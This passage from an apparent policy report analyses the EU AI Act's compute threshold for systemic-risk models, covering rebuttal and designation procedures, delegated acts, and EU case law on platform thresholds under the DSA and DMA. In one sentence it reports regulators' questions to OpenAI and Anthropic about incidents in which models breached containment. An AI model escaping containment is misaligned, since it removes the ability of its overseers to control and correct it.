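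Suppose a company starts planning in January 2027 for a training run of 8 × 10^24 FLOP in July. In April the Commission adopts a delegated act that lowers the threshold to 5 × 10^24, and nobody objects. The change takes effect in July, as training begins. The company has had three months' notice, but it chose its model and rented its chips on the assumption that the heavier duties wouldn't apply.

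To reduce such surprises, Erben and colleagues suggest publishing non-binding forecasts of the threshold's likely future level. For example, if the Commission set the threshold at 10^26 FLOP in December 2026 and expected four- to fivefold growth over the next year, it could announce a likely range of 4 to 5 × 10^26 FLOP for December 2027. The forecast would help companies plan, but it could mislead them if training runs stopped growing or a sudden gain in efficiency justified a lower threshold.

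Raising the threshold requires less notice than lowering it. A company that leaves the upper class can stop its extra work as soon as the law allows, whereas one that enters it has to find evaluators, secure its systems and set up incident reporting. A delay of six to twelve months before a lower threshold applied would cover many projects already under way. During the delay, the Commission could still individually designate a model that posed an immediate danger.

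## What happens when the threshold misclassifies a model?

A provider whose model passes the 10^25 FLOP threshold can argue that the model doesn't belong in the systemic-risk class. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as belonging to the class. Each correction applies to a single model and doesn't change the threshold. The Commission has no deadline for either decision, and as of early December 2026 it does not appear to have announced one of either kind.

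### How a provider contests the classification

The procedure starts when the provider sends a notice, which it must do within two weeks of its model passing the threshold or of learning that the model will. The law as amended in July 2026, reproduced on the European Commission's *Article 52* page, allows the provider to attach "sufficiently substantiated arguments" to that notice. These arguments must show that, because of its specific characteristics, the model exceptionally does not present systemic risks.

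The provider has to supply the evidence. In its guidelines, the European Commission says it will look for arguments "manifestly calling into question" the presumption. The same test appears in the Digital Markets Act, the EU's law on the largest online platforms. A provider whose model is only slightly behind the leading models would probably not meet this test.

The main evidence is benchmark results. Because the notice is often due before training starts, the provider can instead submit forecasts, for example by extrapolating from tests of smaller versions of the model. The Commission also strongly advises providers to describe anything else that affects capability, such as the model's size and design, how they selected the training data, and which tools the model will use.

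If the Commission intends to reject the provider's arguments, it must first send the provider a draft decision and let it respond. The provider can also see its file, except for other parties' confidential information, and the final decision must give reasons. These rights come from general EU law. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* sets more detailed procedural rules, but only for model evaluations and cases that could end in a fine. In those cases, a company has at least 21 days to answer the Commission's preliminary findings. The guidelines set no minimum period for answering a draft rejection.

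The heavier duties still apply while the Commission considers a provider's arguments. If the Commission accepts the arguments, the duties end on the day it informs the provider. If it rejects the arguments, the duties have applied since the model met the condition for the class. A provider that put off its risk assessment while waiting would then have been breaking the law, and the Commission has been able to fine providers for this since August 2026.

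After an acceptance, the provider must notify the Commission again if the facts behind the decision change substantially, or if the provider learns that the information it gave was seriously incomplete or wrong. The Commission can then reverse the decision. It can also designate the model later on other grounds.

### Why promised safeguards don't count

If a provider accepts that its model is among the most capable but argues that filters and monitoring make it safe, the European Commission rejects the argument, whether the safeguards already exist or are only planned. In its view, the model still poses systemic risks, which the provider must keep assessing and reducing under Article 55. The safeguards can help the provider meet these duties.

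If a provider could take its model out of the systemic-risk class by promising a filter against questions about biological weapons, it would then have no duty under Article 55 to test the filter or keep it running.

Hacker, Edwards and Kasirzadeh (2026) argue in *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk* that a model needs more than high-impact capabilities to fall into the class. It must also present a systemic risk as the Act defines it, and a model with near-perfect guardrails might not. This reading has some support, since the question under Article 52 is whether the model presents systemic risks, not only how capable it is. But somebody has to check that the guardrails are near-perfect, and the heavier duties are the Act's main way of making providers do so.

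The guidelines give no example of a highly capable model that would escape the class on this ground. A provider that left dangerous material out of the training data might have a better case than one that relied on a filter, because its model might lack the dangerous ability altogether. It would still have to deal with every other systemic risk that the model's general capabilities could create.

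### A model at 2 × 10^25 FLOP

The argument that a model isn't among the most advanced looks more promising. For example, a company might plan in January 2027 to train a model with 2 × 10^25 FLOP, which is twice the threshold but only 4% of the compute used in the largest known training run. It might forecast that the model will score about 50% on a difficult programming benchmark on which the five best models score between 80% and 90%.

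The company notifies the European Commission before training starts and attaches its forecasts of the model's scores. To judge whether a model has high-impact capabilities, the Commission compares it with the most advanced models at the time of notification, not with "a fixed level of capabilities". Its questions and answers on GPAI models likewise refer to the most advanced models "at any given point in time". The Commission could therefore accept the company's arguments and release the model from the heavier duties, even if a model with those scores might have led the field three years earlier. The threshold would stay at 10^25.

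The outcome would depend on how many models count as "most advanced", which the guidelines do not specify. A company whose new model would rank 25th has a strong case if the term covers the best five models, but a weak one if it covers the best 30. The guidelines also don't specify which benchmarks matter or how large a gap in scores is enough.

The Commission will also consider how far the model's training compute exceeds the threshold. This comparison helps the company in the example, but it will become a worse guide the longer the threshold stays fixed. If leading developers were training models with 10^28 FLOP in a few years, a model trained with 2 × 10^26 FLOP could be far behind theirs and still be at 20 times the threshold.

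Using less compute than the leaders would not be enough to win the argument, because an efficient developer can match larger models with a smaller training run. The decision would therefore depend mostly on forecasts, which come from the company itself. Uuk (2026) reports in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* that several civil society groups asked EU leaders in November 2026 to build the capacity to verify providers' claims about compute and evaluation results, because the most demanding duties rest on self-declarations. Nobody can test a model before it exists, so the best protection against a forecast that is too low is the duty to notify again if the finished model turns out to be better than expected.

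The timing can also disadvantage a provider. If the company's model were going to match the most capable models of January 2027, it would belong in the class, even if stronger models had overtaken it by its release to customers in September. Article 52 provides for arguments only with the notification, so the company would have no clear way to argue its case later.

### Could individual decisions replace a new threshold?

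For one model, a successful argument has almost the same effect as a higher threshold, but it is more precise because an individual decision can take the model's capabilities into account. Raising the threshold to 3 × 10^25 FLOP would free every model below that figure from the presumption, including efficient ones that perform as well as the leading models.

Exempting models one by one would be a heavy load for the enforcement unit's 36 staff. On Epoch AI's mid-2025 list, between 13 and 21 of the 33 models trained with more than 10^25 FLOP used less than 3 × 10^25. The Commission would have needed up to 21 separate procedures to exempt them all, each with its own evidence and reasons, instead of one delegated act raising the threshold.

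A provider that contests its classification doesn't know when it will get a decision, whereas companies can anticipate the months a delegated act usually takes to come into force. If the decision takes six months, the provider may already have evaluated the model, secured its systems and set up incident reporting. A favourable decision would then save it only the cost of continuing to comply.

Individual decisions also give other companies little guidance. Article 52 does not require the Commission to publish its reasons, so a company planning a similar model might never learn that a competitor's arguments had succeeded. The Commission could help by publishing summaries without trade secrets, or by stating in its guidelines how far behind the leading models a model must be for such arguments to succeed.

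Releasing a model because it is behind the leaders also raises a legal problem. Article 52 describes these releases as exceptional and ties them to the model's "specific characteristics", but whether a model is behind depends as much on other companies' models as on the provider's own. The guidelines avoid this problem by treating a lack of high-impact capabilities as a valid argument, though a court could take a narrower view. And if most providers with models just above the threshold won their cases, release would no longer be exceptional.

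Releasing models individually therefore works better as a stopgap than as a substitute for revising the threshold. If a series of providers successfully argued for release, that would be good evidence that the threshold no longer reflects the state of the art, and Article 51(3) requires the Commission to change it when that happens.

### Bringing in a model below the threshold

Wrongly leaving a model out is harder to correct than wrongly including one, because nobody has to report the mistake. Under the Commission's reading of the Act, the provider of a model trained with 6 × 10^24 FLOP has no duty to notify the Commission, even if the model matches the best available. Officials therefore have to find the model themselves or hear about it from someone else.

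Once the Commission knows about a model that the threshold missed, it can designate the model as posing systemic risk, using the criteria in Annex XIII, such as benchmark results and number of users. It must conclude that either the model's capabilities or its impact is equivalent to that of the most advanced models. The Commission can act on its own initiative or after a "qualified alert" from the scientific panel. It can designate only general-purpose AI (GPAI) models, which may rule out specialised ones such as ESM3.

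According to the European Commission's *Article 90* page, the panel may issue an alert if it suspects that a model poses a "concrete identifiable risk at Union level" or meets the conditions for the systemic-risk class. However, the provision on designation refers only to alerts about a concrete risk, so an alert that a model is simply as capable as the leading models does not formally start the designation process. This probably makes little practical difference, since the Commission can still act on its own initiative.

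The panel's rules are in the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454* (2025). An alert goes through these steps:

1. Members prepare the alert, which must name a contact at the provider and set out the facts and reasons. They can do so without a request from the AI Office, though the rules on pay cover only work that the Office has requested.
2. If they need information from the provider, a third of the panel (20 of its 60 members) can authorise a request to the AI Office. The Office may refuse if it considers the request unnecessary or disproportionate.
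3. A majority of the whole panel, so at least 31 members, must approve the alert.
4. The AI Office has two weeks from receiving the complete alert to decide whether to use its powers to demand information, evaluate the model or require changes. If it decides against all of these, it closes the alert.

artificialintelligenceact.eu's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts* (2026) notes that an alert can lead to designation, but this takes a separate decision by the Commission, and neither the two-week deadline nor any other time limit applies to that decision.

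The Commission can also designate a model whose provider should have sent a notification and didn't. The consequences differ from those of the other procedures:

| | Provider contests the presumption | Commission designates under Annex XIII | Provider failed to notify |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who has to make the case | Provider | Commission | Commission |
| Start of the heavier duties | When the model meets the condition | When the Commission informs the provider | When the model met the condition, even if that was months earlier |
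| Possible fine for not notifying | No, if the notice was on time | No | Yes |
| Way out of the class | The Commission accepts the arguments | Reassessment, after at least six months | None specified |

For the model at 6 × 10^24 FLOP, the choice of procedure could affect when the heavier duties began. On a strict reading of Article 51, the model entered the class as soon as it matched the most advanced models, even if no one had noticed. Designation under Annex XIII gives the provider a clear starting date but no time to prepare, because the duties begin as soon as the Commission informs the provider.

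### Leaving the class after designation

A provider can ask for reassessment once six months have passed since its model's designation, and again six months after each decision to maintain it. The request must contain objective, detailed and new reasons that have arisen since the designation. The Commission must take the request into account, but it "may decide to reassess", so the provider has no right to a full reassessment.

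The provider could cite newer, better models as the new reason. If the Commission designated a model in March 2027 because it matched the leading models, and three stronger generations had appeared by September, the provider could argue that the comparison no longer held. That argument would be much weaker if the Commission had relied on the model's impact, such as its millions of users, because competitors' progress does not reduce the number of users.

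Hacker and colleagues object that the moving standard creates a "moving target problem", in which new models cause older ones to lose their classification even though the older models are just as risky and companies still use them in the same ways. They add that the standard becomes unclear when progress slows, because many models may then perform about equally well.

Designating models by their impact solves only part of the problem. If an older model could still help someone carry out a serious attack, the Commission could argue that its impact was equivalent to that of the leading models and keep it in the systemic-risk class. But the Act's definition ties systemic risk to high-impact capabilities. Hacker and colleagues would prefer a broader definition, but they conclude that the present one covers only risks that are significantly greater in the most advanced models. On that reading,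 a danger that old and new models share equally is not systemic, however serious it is. The Commission's text of Article 51 mentions capabilities and impact as alternatives, which suggests a broader reading, but only the Court of Justice could settle the question.

### Decisions up to December 2026

The Commission has had the power to take these decisions since 2 August 2025. As of early December 2026, it does not appear to have announced accepting or rejecting a provider's arguments, designating a model or receiving a qualified alert. It may have decided some cases privately.

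The Commission gained the power to designate models ten months before it appointed the scientific panel's members on 1 June 2026. The Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*, published on 25 November, says the panel was still planning its first work on evaluations, cyberattacks, manipulation, weapons and loss of control. The panel had also contributed questions to the AI Office's requests to OpenAI and Anthropic about incidents in which models breached containment. The announcement mentions no alerts.

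The Commission also seems not to have published the list of models with systemic risk that Article 52 requires it to publish and keep up to date, while protecting trade secrets. The list would help companies that modify another developer's model without knowing how much compute went into the original. A substitute threshold determines whether these companies become providers, and it is a hundred times higher if the original model carries systemic risk. Without the list, they may not be able to tell which threshold applies, and so whether they have become providers.

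## What legal steps does changing a threshold take?

To change the 10^25 FLOP threshold, the Commission must adopt a delegated act and give Parliament and the Council time to block it. A change that the AI Office began in January 2027 would probably take effect between late August 2027 and the end of April 2028. The EU's treaties let the Commission adjust the number, but probably not so far that the change undoes lawmakers' choice to regulate the most capable models. The Commission can change the thresholds in its guidelines simply by publishing a new version, but those thresholds carry much less legal weight.

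### From draft to law

The European Commission's *Article 97* page, which gives the law as amended in July 2026, contains most of the procedure. General EU rules and practice supply the rest:

1. The AI Office collects evidence, consults the outside groups that Recital 111 lists, and drafts the act.
2. The Commission consults experts from each member state. They advise on the draft but do not vote on it.
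3. The Commission publishes the draft for public feedback, normally for four weeks.
4. The Commission adopts the act and notifies Parliament and the Council at the same time.
5. Parliament and the Council have three months to object, and either can extend the period by another three. The wait ends early if both say they will not object.
6. If neither objects, the act appears in the Official Journal, the EU's legal gazette. It enters into force on the date it specifies or, by default, on the twentieth day after publication.

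In its consultations on a recent climate measure, for example, the European Commission also sent the papers for its expert meetings to Parliament and the Council, so both could follow the work before the formal objection period began. It then published the draft from 8 December 2025 to 5 January 2026, received feedback from 33 organisations, and discussed it with the experts on 22 January.

The table applies these steps to a change in the compute threshold. The Act fixes the length of only the objection period, so the drafting and consultation dates are assumptions.

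| Step | Faster case | Slower case |
|---|---|---|
| Drafting and first expert meetings | January and February 2027 | January to May 2027 |
| Public feedback | 1 to 29 March | 1 to 29 June |
| Further expert discussion, final text, translation | April | July to September |
| Adoption and notification | 3 May | 1 October |
| End of the objection period | 3 August | 1 April 2028, after an extension |
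| Publication | 10 August | 10 April 2028 |
| Entry into force | 30 August 2027 | 30 April 2028 |

The faster case could take several weeks less if Parliament and the Council both gave early approval, or if the review planned for 2026 had already produced much of the evidence. A lower threshold would probably take longer to apply, because the Commission would have good reason to give developers extra notice.

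### How Parliament or the Council can stop a change

Parliament can block a delegated act with the votes of a majority of all its members, currently 361 of 720, so abstaining or staying away has the same effect as voting against the objection. The Council needs a qualified majority, which for an objection means at least 20 of the 27 governments, representing at least 65% of the EU's population.

Neither Parliament nor the Council can amend the delegated act. If the Commission proposed 10^26 FLOP and most members of Parliament preferred 3 × 10^25, they could only reject the proposal and leave the threshold at 10^25. The Commission could then adopt a different delegated act or propose ordinary legislation.

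Objections rarely succeed. *A dearth of legislative vetoes* (Kaeding and Stack, 2016) counts the vetoes from 2006 to 2016, both of delegated acts and of measures under an older procedure with a similar veto. Parliament blocked 13 measures, including five delegated acts, which was less than 0.8% of those it received. The Council blocked 14, including two delegated acts, or about 0.2%.

These figures may understate the two institutions' influence. Kaeding and Stack argue that the Commission dislikes public defeats and so tends to accommodate likely objections in advance. The negotiations over these objections usually happen in private, so the theory is hard to test.

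Parliament has used its veto more recently. In April 2024 it voted by 388 to 188 to reject a new definition of "engineered nanomaterials" in the EU's rules on novel foods, according to Parltrack's *Definition of ‘engineered nanomaterials’*. The case is fairly close to that of the compute threshold, because the definition helps decide which foods need approval before sale. In February 2022 Parliament rejected an act on the EU's fisheries fund by 368 votes to 297, as Parltrack also reports. That was only 15 votes more than the 353 it needed, a majority of its 705 members at the time.

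Parliament or the Council can also revoke the power at any time, by the same majority that an objection requires. The revocation takes effect the day after it is published or on a later date. Either institution can also stop the automatic renewal in 2029 by opposing it at least three months before the five-year term ends, which means by about the start of May.

Revoking the Commission's power to adopt delegated acts does not cancel those already in force. If the Commission raised the threshold to 10^26 FLOP in 2027 and the Council revoked the power in 2028, the threshold would stay at 10^26 until lawmakers amended the Act.

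### The limit in Article 290

Article 290 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union lets lawmakers delegate power only over "non-essential elements" of a law. They must decide the essential elements themselves and define the aims, content, scope and duration of any power they delegate.

The leading case on what counts as essential is the Court of Justice's *European Parliament v Council of the European Union* (2012), Case C-355/10. Parliament challenged rules on sea patrols that the Council had adopted under the EU's border code. The code allowed "additional measures" on border surveillance, provided they affected only non-essential elements. The Council had used this power to let border guards stop, search and seize ships and take the people on board to another country. The rules also gave priority to landing rescued people in the non-EU country from which their ship had come.

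The Court annulled the rules because deciding how much force border guards may use, and against whom, meant weighing conflicting interests, which is a political choice for lawmakers. It also held that the powers could interfere so seriously with people's fundamental rights that lawmakers had to be involved.

The Court held that judges must be able to review which parts of a law are essential, using objective factors and taking account of the field in question. It rejected the argument by the Council and the Commission that lawmakers can decide this for themselves. So although Article 51(3) of the AI Act expressly lets the Commission amend the threshold, a court could still hold that a particular amendment goes too far.

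The case arose under the older veto procedure, but the same limit on essential elements applied there. The test is imprecise because almost any threshold involves some weighing of costs and benefits. It is still possible to say which changes to the AI Act would be safest.

### Three changes to the AI Act's threshold

Raising the threshold from 10^25 to 10^26 FLOP would probably be lawful. Article 51(3) provides for this kind of change, and Recital 111 describes the current figure as initial. Lawmakers made the main political choice when they imposed heavier duties on providers of the most capable models. The threshold helps identify those models, and a model below the new threshold would still count as one of them if it had high-impact capabilities.

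The Commission's reasons for changing a threshold might be easier to challenge than its power to do so. Article 51(3) allows changes so that the thresholds "reflect the state of the art". Evidence of larger training runs or more efficient chips would fit that purpose, but a shortage of staff at the AI Office or a wish to help European companies would not. EU courts usually give the Commission considerable discretion in technical assessments, but they check that it used its power for the purpose lawmakers intended.

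**Replacing compute with benchmarks** is more doubtful. Article 51(3) lets the European Commission "amend" thresholds but only "supplement" benchmarks and indicators. This most naturally means that the Commission can add a benchmark test alongside the compute threshold. Deleting the compute threshold would go further, and it would also affect the Act's notification rules. Benchmark results come only after training, so many providers would no longer have to notify the Commission before the main training run.

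It is reasonable to argue that a good benchmark test would follow the lawmakers' choice more closely than compute does, because the Act defines the upper class of models by capability and already says that benchmarks should help measure it. The Commission could avoid most of the legal risk by keeping a compute threshold and adding a second presumption for models that score above a certain level on benchmarks.

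Raising the threshold to 10^28 FLOP, about 20 times the compute of the largest known training run, would be the hardest change to defend. No known model would be subject to the presumption, and providers would no longer have to notify the Commission of new models on the basis of compute. Lawmakers adopted binding rules for foundation models despite opposition from France, Germany and Italy in 2023, and a delegated act that removed most of those rules' practical effect would reopen that decision.

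The Commission could reply that the definition of systemic risk had not changed and that it could still designate models individually. But it would have to explain how a threshold far above every known model reflects the state of the art. Cutting the threshold to 10^23 FLOP would instead erase the distinction between the two classes.

Parliament could challenge any of these changes in court even if it had not objected in time. In the sea-patrol case, the Council argued that Parliament had lost its right to sue by staying silent. The Court rejected that argument, reasoning that political scrutiny cannot replace judicial review.

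### The fee judgments for TikTok and Meta

A change within the Commission's powers can still fail if the Commission adopts it in the wrong legal form. Two cases about fees under the Digital Services Act (DSA), the EU's law on online platforms, show why.

The DSA makes the largest platforms pay for their own supervision. Each platform's annual fee must be proportionate to its average number of monthly active users in the EU, and the Commission must set out the detailed method for calculating fees in a delegated act. The act it adopted in March 2023 contained a formula based on user numbers but no method for counting users. It only allowed the Commission to rely on companies' reports, information it had requested, or any other information available to it.

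When the Commission set the first fees in November 2023, it took data from two outside firms, SensorTower and Similarweb, and applied one method to every platform. It did not use the platforms' own figures, because they had counted users in different ways and some had withheld details. It attached a description of the method to each fee decision. Those decisions were implementing acts, which Parliament and the Council cannot veto.

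TikTok sued, and in *TikTok Technology v Commission* (2025), Case T-58/24, the General Court, the lower of the EU's two courts, accepted that a common method was fair and that the Commission could use outside data. But it held that counting users was an "essential and indispensable element" of setting the fee. The Commission therefore had to set out the method in a delegated act, and could not avoid the scrutiny such acts receive by attaching the method to individual decisions.

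The Commission argued that the document only explained its reasoning. The General Court replied that a long, general text that applied to every platform was a method, whatever its purpose. The Commission also said that putting so much detail in a delegated act would be counterproductive, because it might have to update the method every year. The judges were not convinced, partly because the DSA provides for the Commission to use delegated acts to keep the counting of users up to date.

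On the same day, 10 September 2025, the General Court annulled the equivalent supervisory fee decision for Meta's Facebook and Instagram in Case T-55/24 (de la Vega, 2025, *General Court annuls implementing decisions determining the supervisory fee*).

Neither company got its money back immediately. The court kept the decisions in effect until the Commission corrects the problem, for at most 12 months after the judgments become final, because it had found no fault with the duty to pay and sudden refunds could have left the Commission without funds for supervision. The Commission described the remedy as a "formal correction", according to Brussels Signal's *Meta and TikTok defeat European Commission in court on DSA fees* (2025). However, the Commission must put the method through the full procedure for delegated acts before it can set the 2023 fees again.

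The Commission appealed the Meta judgment on 20 November 2025, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission filed appeal against General Court judgment*. The Commission's *Report from the Commission to the European Parliament and the Council* (2026) lists both judgments as under appeal, in Cases C-744/25 P and C-745/25 P. It also lists nine other cases that Meta, TikTok, Google, Amazon, Zalando and Stripchat brought over the fees for 2024 and 2025. As of early December 2026, the Court of Justice does not appear to have ruled on either appeal, so the 12-month limit has not started to run.

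The judgments suggest that putting general rules in individual decisions under the AI Act would be legally risky. Suppose the Commission added a benchmark threshold but left the choice of tests, their weights and the reference model to an annex in each designation. A provider could argue that those details decide who is above the threshold and should have gone through Parliament and the Council.

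### What force do thresholds in guidelines have?

The 10^23 FLOP threshold for GPAI models and the one-third rule for modified models exist only in guidelines, which do not bind providers or courts.

Guidelines restrict the Commission to some extent. EU courts expect an authority to follow its published guidelines or give a good reason for departing from them, because the authority must treat companies equally and companies may have relied on the guidelines. A company that trained a model with 5 × 10^22 FLOP and concluded that it had no duties would have a strong defence against a fine, unless its model clearly fell under one of the exceptions in the guidelines.

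A direct action to annul the guidelines would probably fail, because the EU courts can annul only acts with binding legal effects. Whether a document has such effects does not depend on its title. In the sea-patrol case, one part of the rules consisted of "non-binding guidelines", but the Court of Justice treated them as binding because they formed part of an operational plan that participants had to follow. The AI Act does not require providers to follow the GPAI guidelines in that way.

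The more realistic route is to challenge a decision that applies a threshold. Suppose the Commission fined a company for breaching Article 53, and the company's model took 2 × 10^23 FLOP to train but only drafts contract clauses. The company could argue in court that the model lacks the "significant generality" the Act requires. Exceeding 10^23 FLOP would not settle the case, and the judges could cancel, reduce or increase the fine.

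Large companies already bring such challenges under the DSA. Amazon and Zalando, for example, lost cases against their designation as very large platforms and have appealed (Peers, 2026, *Digital Services Act*). But a small company may be unwilling to risk a fine by waiting for a decision. The question could also reach the Court of Justice through a national court, for instance if a customer sued a developer for the documentation that Article 53 requires GPAI providers to supply.

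The guidelines are most open to challenge where they affect the 10^25 threshold. The Commission could move models into the systemic-risk class by changing the rules for counting compute, for instance by dropping the exemption for distillation, without Parliament having a chance to object.

A provider could compare this with the TikTok case, since the compute threshold depends on counting operations just as the fee depends on counting users. Article 53(5) of the AI Act gives the argument some support because it lets the Commission adopt delegated acts on how to measure and calculate training compute for providers' technical documentation. This suggests that lawmakers saw measurement as a suitable subject for such acts.

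The comparison is limited because the DSA expressly requires a delegated act to contain the "detailed methodology" for fees, while the AI Act has no such requirement for counting compute under Article 51. The Commission can also say that its guidelines only interpret the word "cumulative" and leave the final answer to the courts. The argument is weaker still against the 10^23 threshold and the one-third rule, because the Act reserves neither subject for a delegated act.

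### Could another body set the threshold?

An older line of cases limits how far EU institutions can hand their powers to other bodies. It began in 1958 with *Meroni v High Authority*, in which an Italian steel company contested a levy on scrap metal. The High Authority, a forerunner of the Commission, had left much of the levy scheme to two bodies set up under Belgian private law. The Court of Justice ruled that an institution may delegate clearly defined executive tasks, but not broad discretion to make policy.

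The Court has since allowed EU agencies some real power. In Case C-270/12 (2014), it upheld the right of the EU's financial markets agency to ban short selling (betting that a price will fall) in emergencies, because the law set precise conditions for such bans.

These cases hardly affect the AI Office, which is part of the Commission and has no separate legal identity. Its staff can prepare a new threshold, but the Commission adopts it and defends it in court. The cases would matter more if lawmakers created an independent AI agency with the power to issue thresholds, as RCG proposed in 2023. Such an agency could gather evidence and draft the change, as the EU's financial agencies do for many technical rules, but it probably could not choose the number freely.

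The *Meroni* principle could also make an automatic formula legally vulnerable. If a delegated act set the threshold at one-tenth of the largest training run on Epoch AI's public list, a private organisation's estimate would determine which companies had the heavier duties. The Commission would be on safer legal ground if it used the list as evidence and chose the number itself.

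## What do the thresholds for large online platforms show?

The EU's two main laws on large online platforms, the Digital Services Act (DSA) and the Digital Markets Act (DMA), also use numerical thresholds to identify the companies with the heaviest duties. The Commission has far less freedom to change those thresholds than to change the AI Act's. It can adjust the DSA's threshold only to follow changes in the EU's population, and it cannot change the DMA's thresholds at all. Such limits would not suit training compute, which grows much faster. The more useful lessons for the AI Act concern how to count and how companies can contest their classification, and the EU courts have already ruled on both.

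### The DSA's threshold of 45 million users

The heaviest DSA duties apply to online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million average monthly users in the EU. Their providers must assess and reduce risks to society, pay for independent audits and give researchers access to data. Providers publish their user numbers at least every six months, and the Commission designates services that reach the threshold.

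The threshold is a tenth of the EU's population. Lawmakers reasoned that once a service reaches a significant share of the population, its risks can have a disproportionate effect on society.

Article 33 of the DSA requires the Commission to adjust the user threshold by delegated act if the EU's population rises or falls by at least 5% from its 2020 level. The new threshold must equal a tenth of the population, rounded to whole millions. The EU had about 447 million people in 2020 and about 450 million in 2025, so no adjustment is due. If the population reached 480 million, the threshold would have to be 48 million. The Commission could not choose a lower number to cover smaller platforms or a higher one to make up for a staff shortage.

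On 31 August 2026 the Commission designated ChatGPT as a very large search engine, and Reddit and Roblox as very large platforms, after all three declared at least 45 million users. Designated services have four months to comply, so these three have until January 2027 to meet the extra duties, according to the European Commission's *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*. OpenAI therefore has duties under the Digital Services Act because of ChatGPT's user numbers, and under the AI Act because of the compute used to train its largest models.

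### Zalando and the missing counting method

The DSA also allows the Commission to adopt a delegated act setting a method for counting users. It had not done so when it designated the first large platforms in April 2023, and companies counted in different ways.

The German fashion retailer Zalando sells its own goods and also hosts other sellers through a partner programme. Only the partner programme makes it an "online platform" under the DSA. About 83 million people a month used the whole site, but Zalando argued that only about 30 million should count, based on the partners' share of sales. The counting method therefore determined whether Zalando was above the threshold.

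The General Court dismissed Zalando's case (T-348/23) on 3 September 2025. Digital Watch's *CJEU confirms Zalando’s status as very large online platform under DSA* explains that the Commission could count all 83 million users because Zalando could not tell which of them had seen content from its partners. The court also rejected Zalando's arguments about legal certainty, equal treatment and proportionality. Zalando told Euronews that the lack of a common method still led to "an incoherent, uneven application of the law".

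Meta and TikTok won their fee cases a week later because the DSA requires the method for counting users to be set in a delegated act when it is used for fees, but makes such an act optional for designation.

Providers of AI models are better off than Zalando was in 2023, because the Commission's guidelines already explain what to count. But the Zalando judgment suggests that a company may be held to a higher count if its records are too poor to support a lower one. Suppose a developer's chips performed 1.3 × 10^25 operations during a project, and the developer claims that 4 × 10^24 of them went to experiments that don't count. If it can prove this, its total is 9 × 10^24 FLOP, below the AI Act's threshold. If it cannot, the Commission could cite Zalando and count all the operations. The judgment would not settle the case, since the two laws define what counts differently.

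### Amazon's challenge to the threshold itself

Amazon accepted that its store had more than 45 million users, but argued in Case T-367/23 that the threshold was unlawful for online marketplaces because it imposed heavy costs on services that did not create systemic risks. The General Court (2025) dismissed the case on 19 November 2025.

Lawmakers have broad discretion over political, economic and social choices, so the court asked only whether the threshold was "manifestly inappropriate". It found that large marketplaces can spread illegal content and dangerous products, and that more people can buy those products when a marketplace has more users. It also rejected Amazon's argument that a "systemic" risk must spread through a connected system, as it can between banks. The DSA addresses risks that could affect a significant part of the population.

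Amazon suggested that lawmakers could have used qualitative criteria, or a presumption that companies could rebut, as in the DMA. It argued that this would take little extra work because few platforms are large enough to qualify. But the Commission had considered qualitative criteria before proposing the DSA and concluded that judging each case separately would be slower, more expensive and less certain. Amazon did not dispute the extra time and cost. The General Court held that such criteria would delay the duties and take resources from the Commission's other work.

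This reasoning would help the EU defend the AI Act's threshold of 10^25 FLOP. Lawmakers chose that number, as they did for platforms, and they also gave providers a chance to rebut it, which Amazon had wanted. If the Commission chose the number instead, it would also have to stay within the limits on delegated powers.

The AI Act's measure is also less closely connected to harm. A platform with more users can expose more people to a dangerous product, whereas training compute indicates risk only indirectly. Suppose a provider had heavier duties because it trained a mediocre model with 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP, while a rival avoided those duties with a much better model trained with 5 × 10^24 FLOP. The provider could argue that the threshold treated the two companies unequally. That argument would be stronger if training became more efficient and the threshold didn't change, although a court might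 reply that the Act already allows corrections for individual models.

As of early December 2026, the Court of Justice does not appear to have decided Zalando's or Amazon's appeal. On 14 October, the General Court ruled on a similar challenge from the operator of the adult website Stripchat. The operator lost, according to Punto Informatico's *Stripchat deve rispettare il DSA*, but has until late December to appeal.

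### The DMA combines numbers with judgement

The DMA regulates "gatekeepers", companies whose services many businesses need in order to reach consumers. Article 3 sets three requirements and, for each, numbers that create a presumption:

| Requirement | The Commission presumes it is met if |
|---|---|
| Significant impact on the EU market | The company had EU turnover of at least €7.5 billion in each of the last three financial years, or an average market value of at least €75 billion in the last one, and offers the same service in at least three member states |
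| Important gateway between businesses and consumers | The service had at least 45 million monthly end users and 10,000 yearly business users in the EU in the last financial year |
| Entrenched and durable position | The service reached both user numbers in each of the last three financial years |

A company that meets all three sets of thresholds must notify the Commission within two months. The Commission then has 45 working days to decide whether to designate the company. The Commission cannot change the thresholds, but it can update the method for counting users. Lawmakers put that method in an annex to the DMA and so avoided the gap in the DSA that led to the dispute with Zalando.

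The Commission can also designate a company that falls short of the thresholds, after a market investigation into factors such as network effects and how hard it is for users to switch. It did this in April 2024 for iPadOS, the operating system on Apple's tablets. iPadOS had slightly fewer end users than required but 11 times the required number of business users.

### Why ByteDance failed to rebut the presumption

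According to the law firm Macfarlanes, TikTok's owner, ByteDance, was the only gatekeeper that did not meet the EU turnover test. It qualified through its global market value. When it notified the Commission in July 2023, it argued that most of this value came from China, that TikTok's users also used other social networks, and that rivals had copied its short videos. The Commission rejected these arguments without a market investigation and designated ByteDance in September.

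The General Court upheld the decision in July 2024 (Case T-1077/23). It held that the company's arguments had to show "with a high degree of plausibility" that the presumption was in doubt. Wolters Kluwer's *Take a Big Basket, Everyone Looks Small* sets out how the court dealt with two of them:

- **Value in China.** The Commission had been wrong to treat ByteDance's low EU turnover as irrelevant, since low turnover could help show that a company had only a limited presence in the EU. But ByteDance had not shown that it was unable to use its global wealth to strengthen TikTok in Europe.
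- **Use of several networks.** Many people already had Facebook and Instagram accounts when TikTok arrived. The court thought it unsurprising that they kept using them, and did not accept this as evidence that TikTok was unimportant.

ByteDance's appeal (C-627/24 P) is still pending. On 15 October 2026, Advocate General Andrea Biondi recommended that the Court of Justice dismiss the parts of the appeal it had asked him to examine. *The DMA's first opinion, and the case law it walked past* (Schrepel, 2026) describes the proposed standard as stricter than ByteDance wanted but short of near certainty. Arguments would have to be "genuinely compelling" and have no obvious weaknesses. The Commission could not reject arguments that met this standard without first opening a market investigation.

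The opinion does not bind the Court, which does not appear to have given judgment as of early December.

### Why Microsoft succeeded with Edge

Microsoft's Edge browser had enough users to meet the threshold, but after a market investigation, the Commission accepted in February 2024 that Edge was not an important gateway between businesses and consumers.

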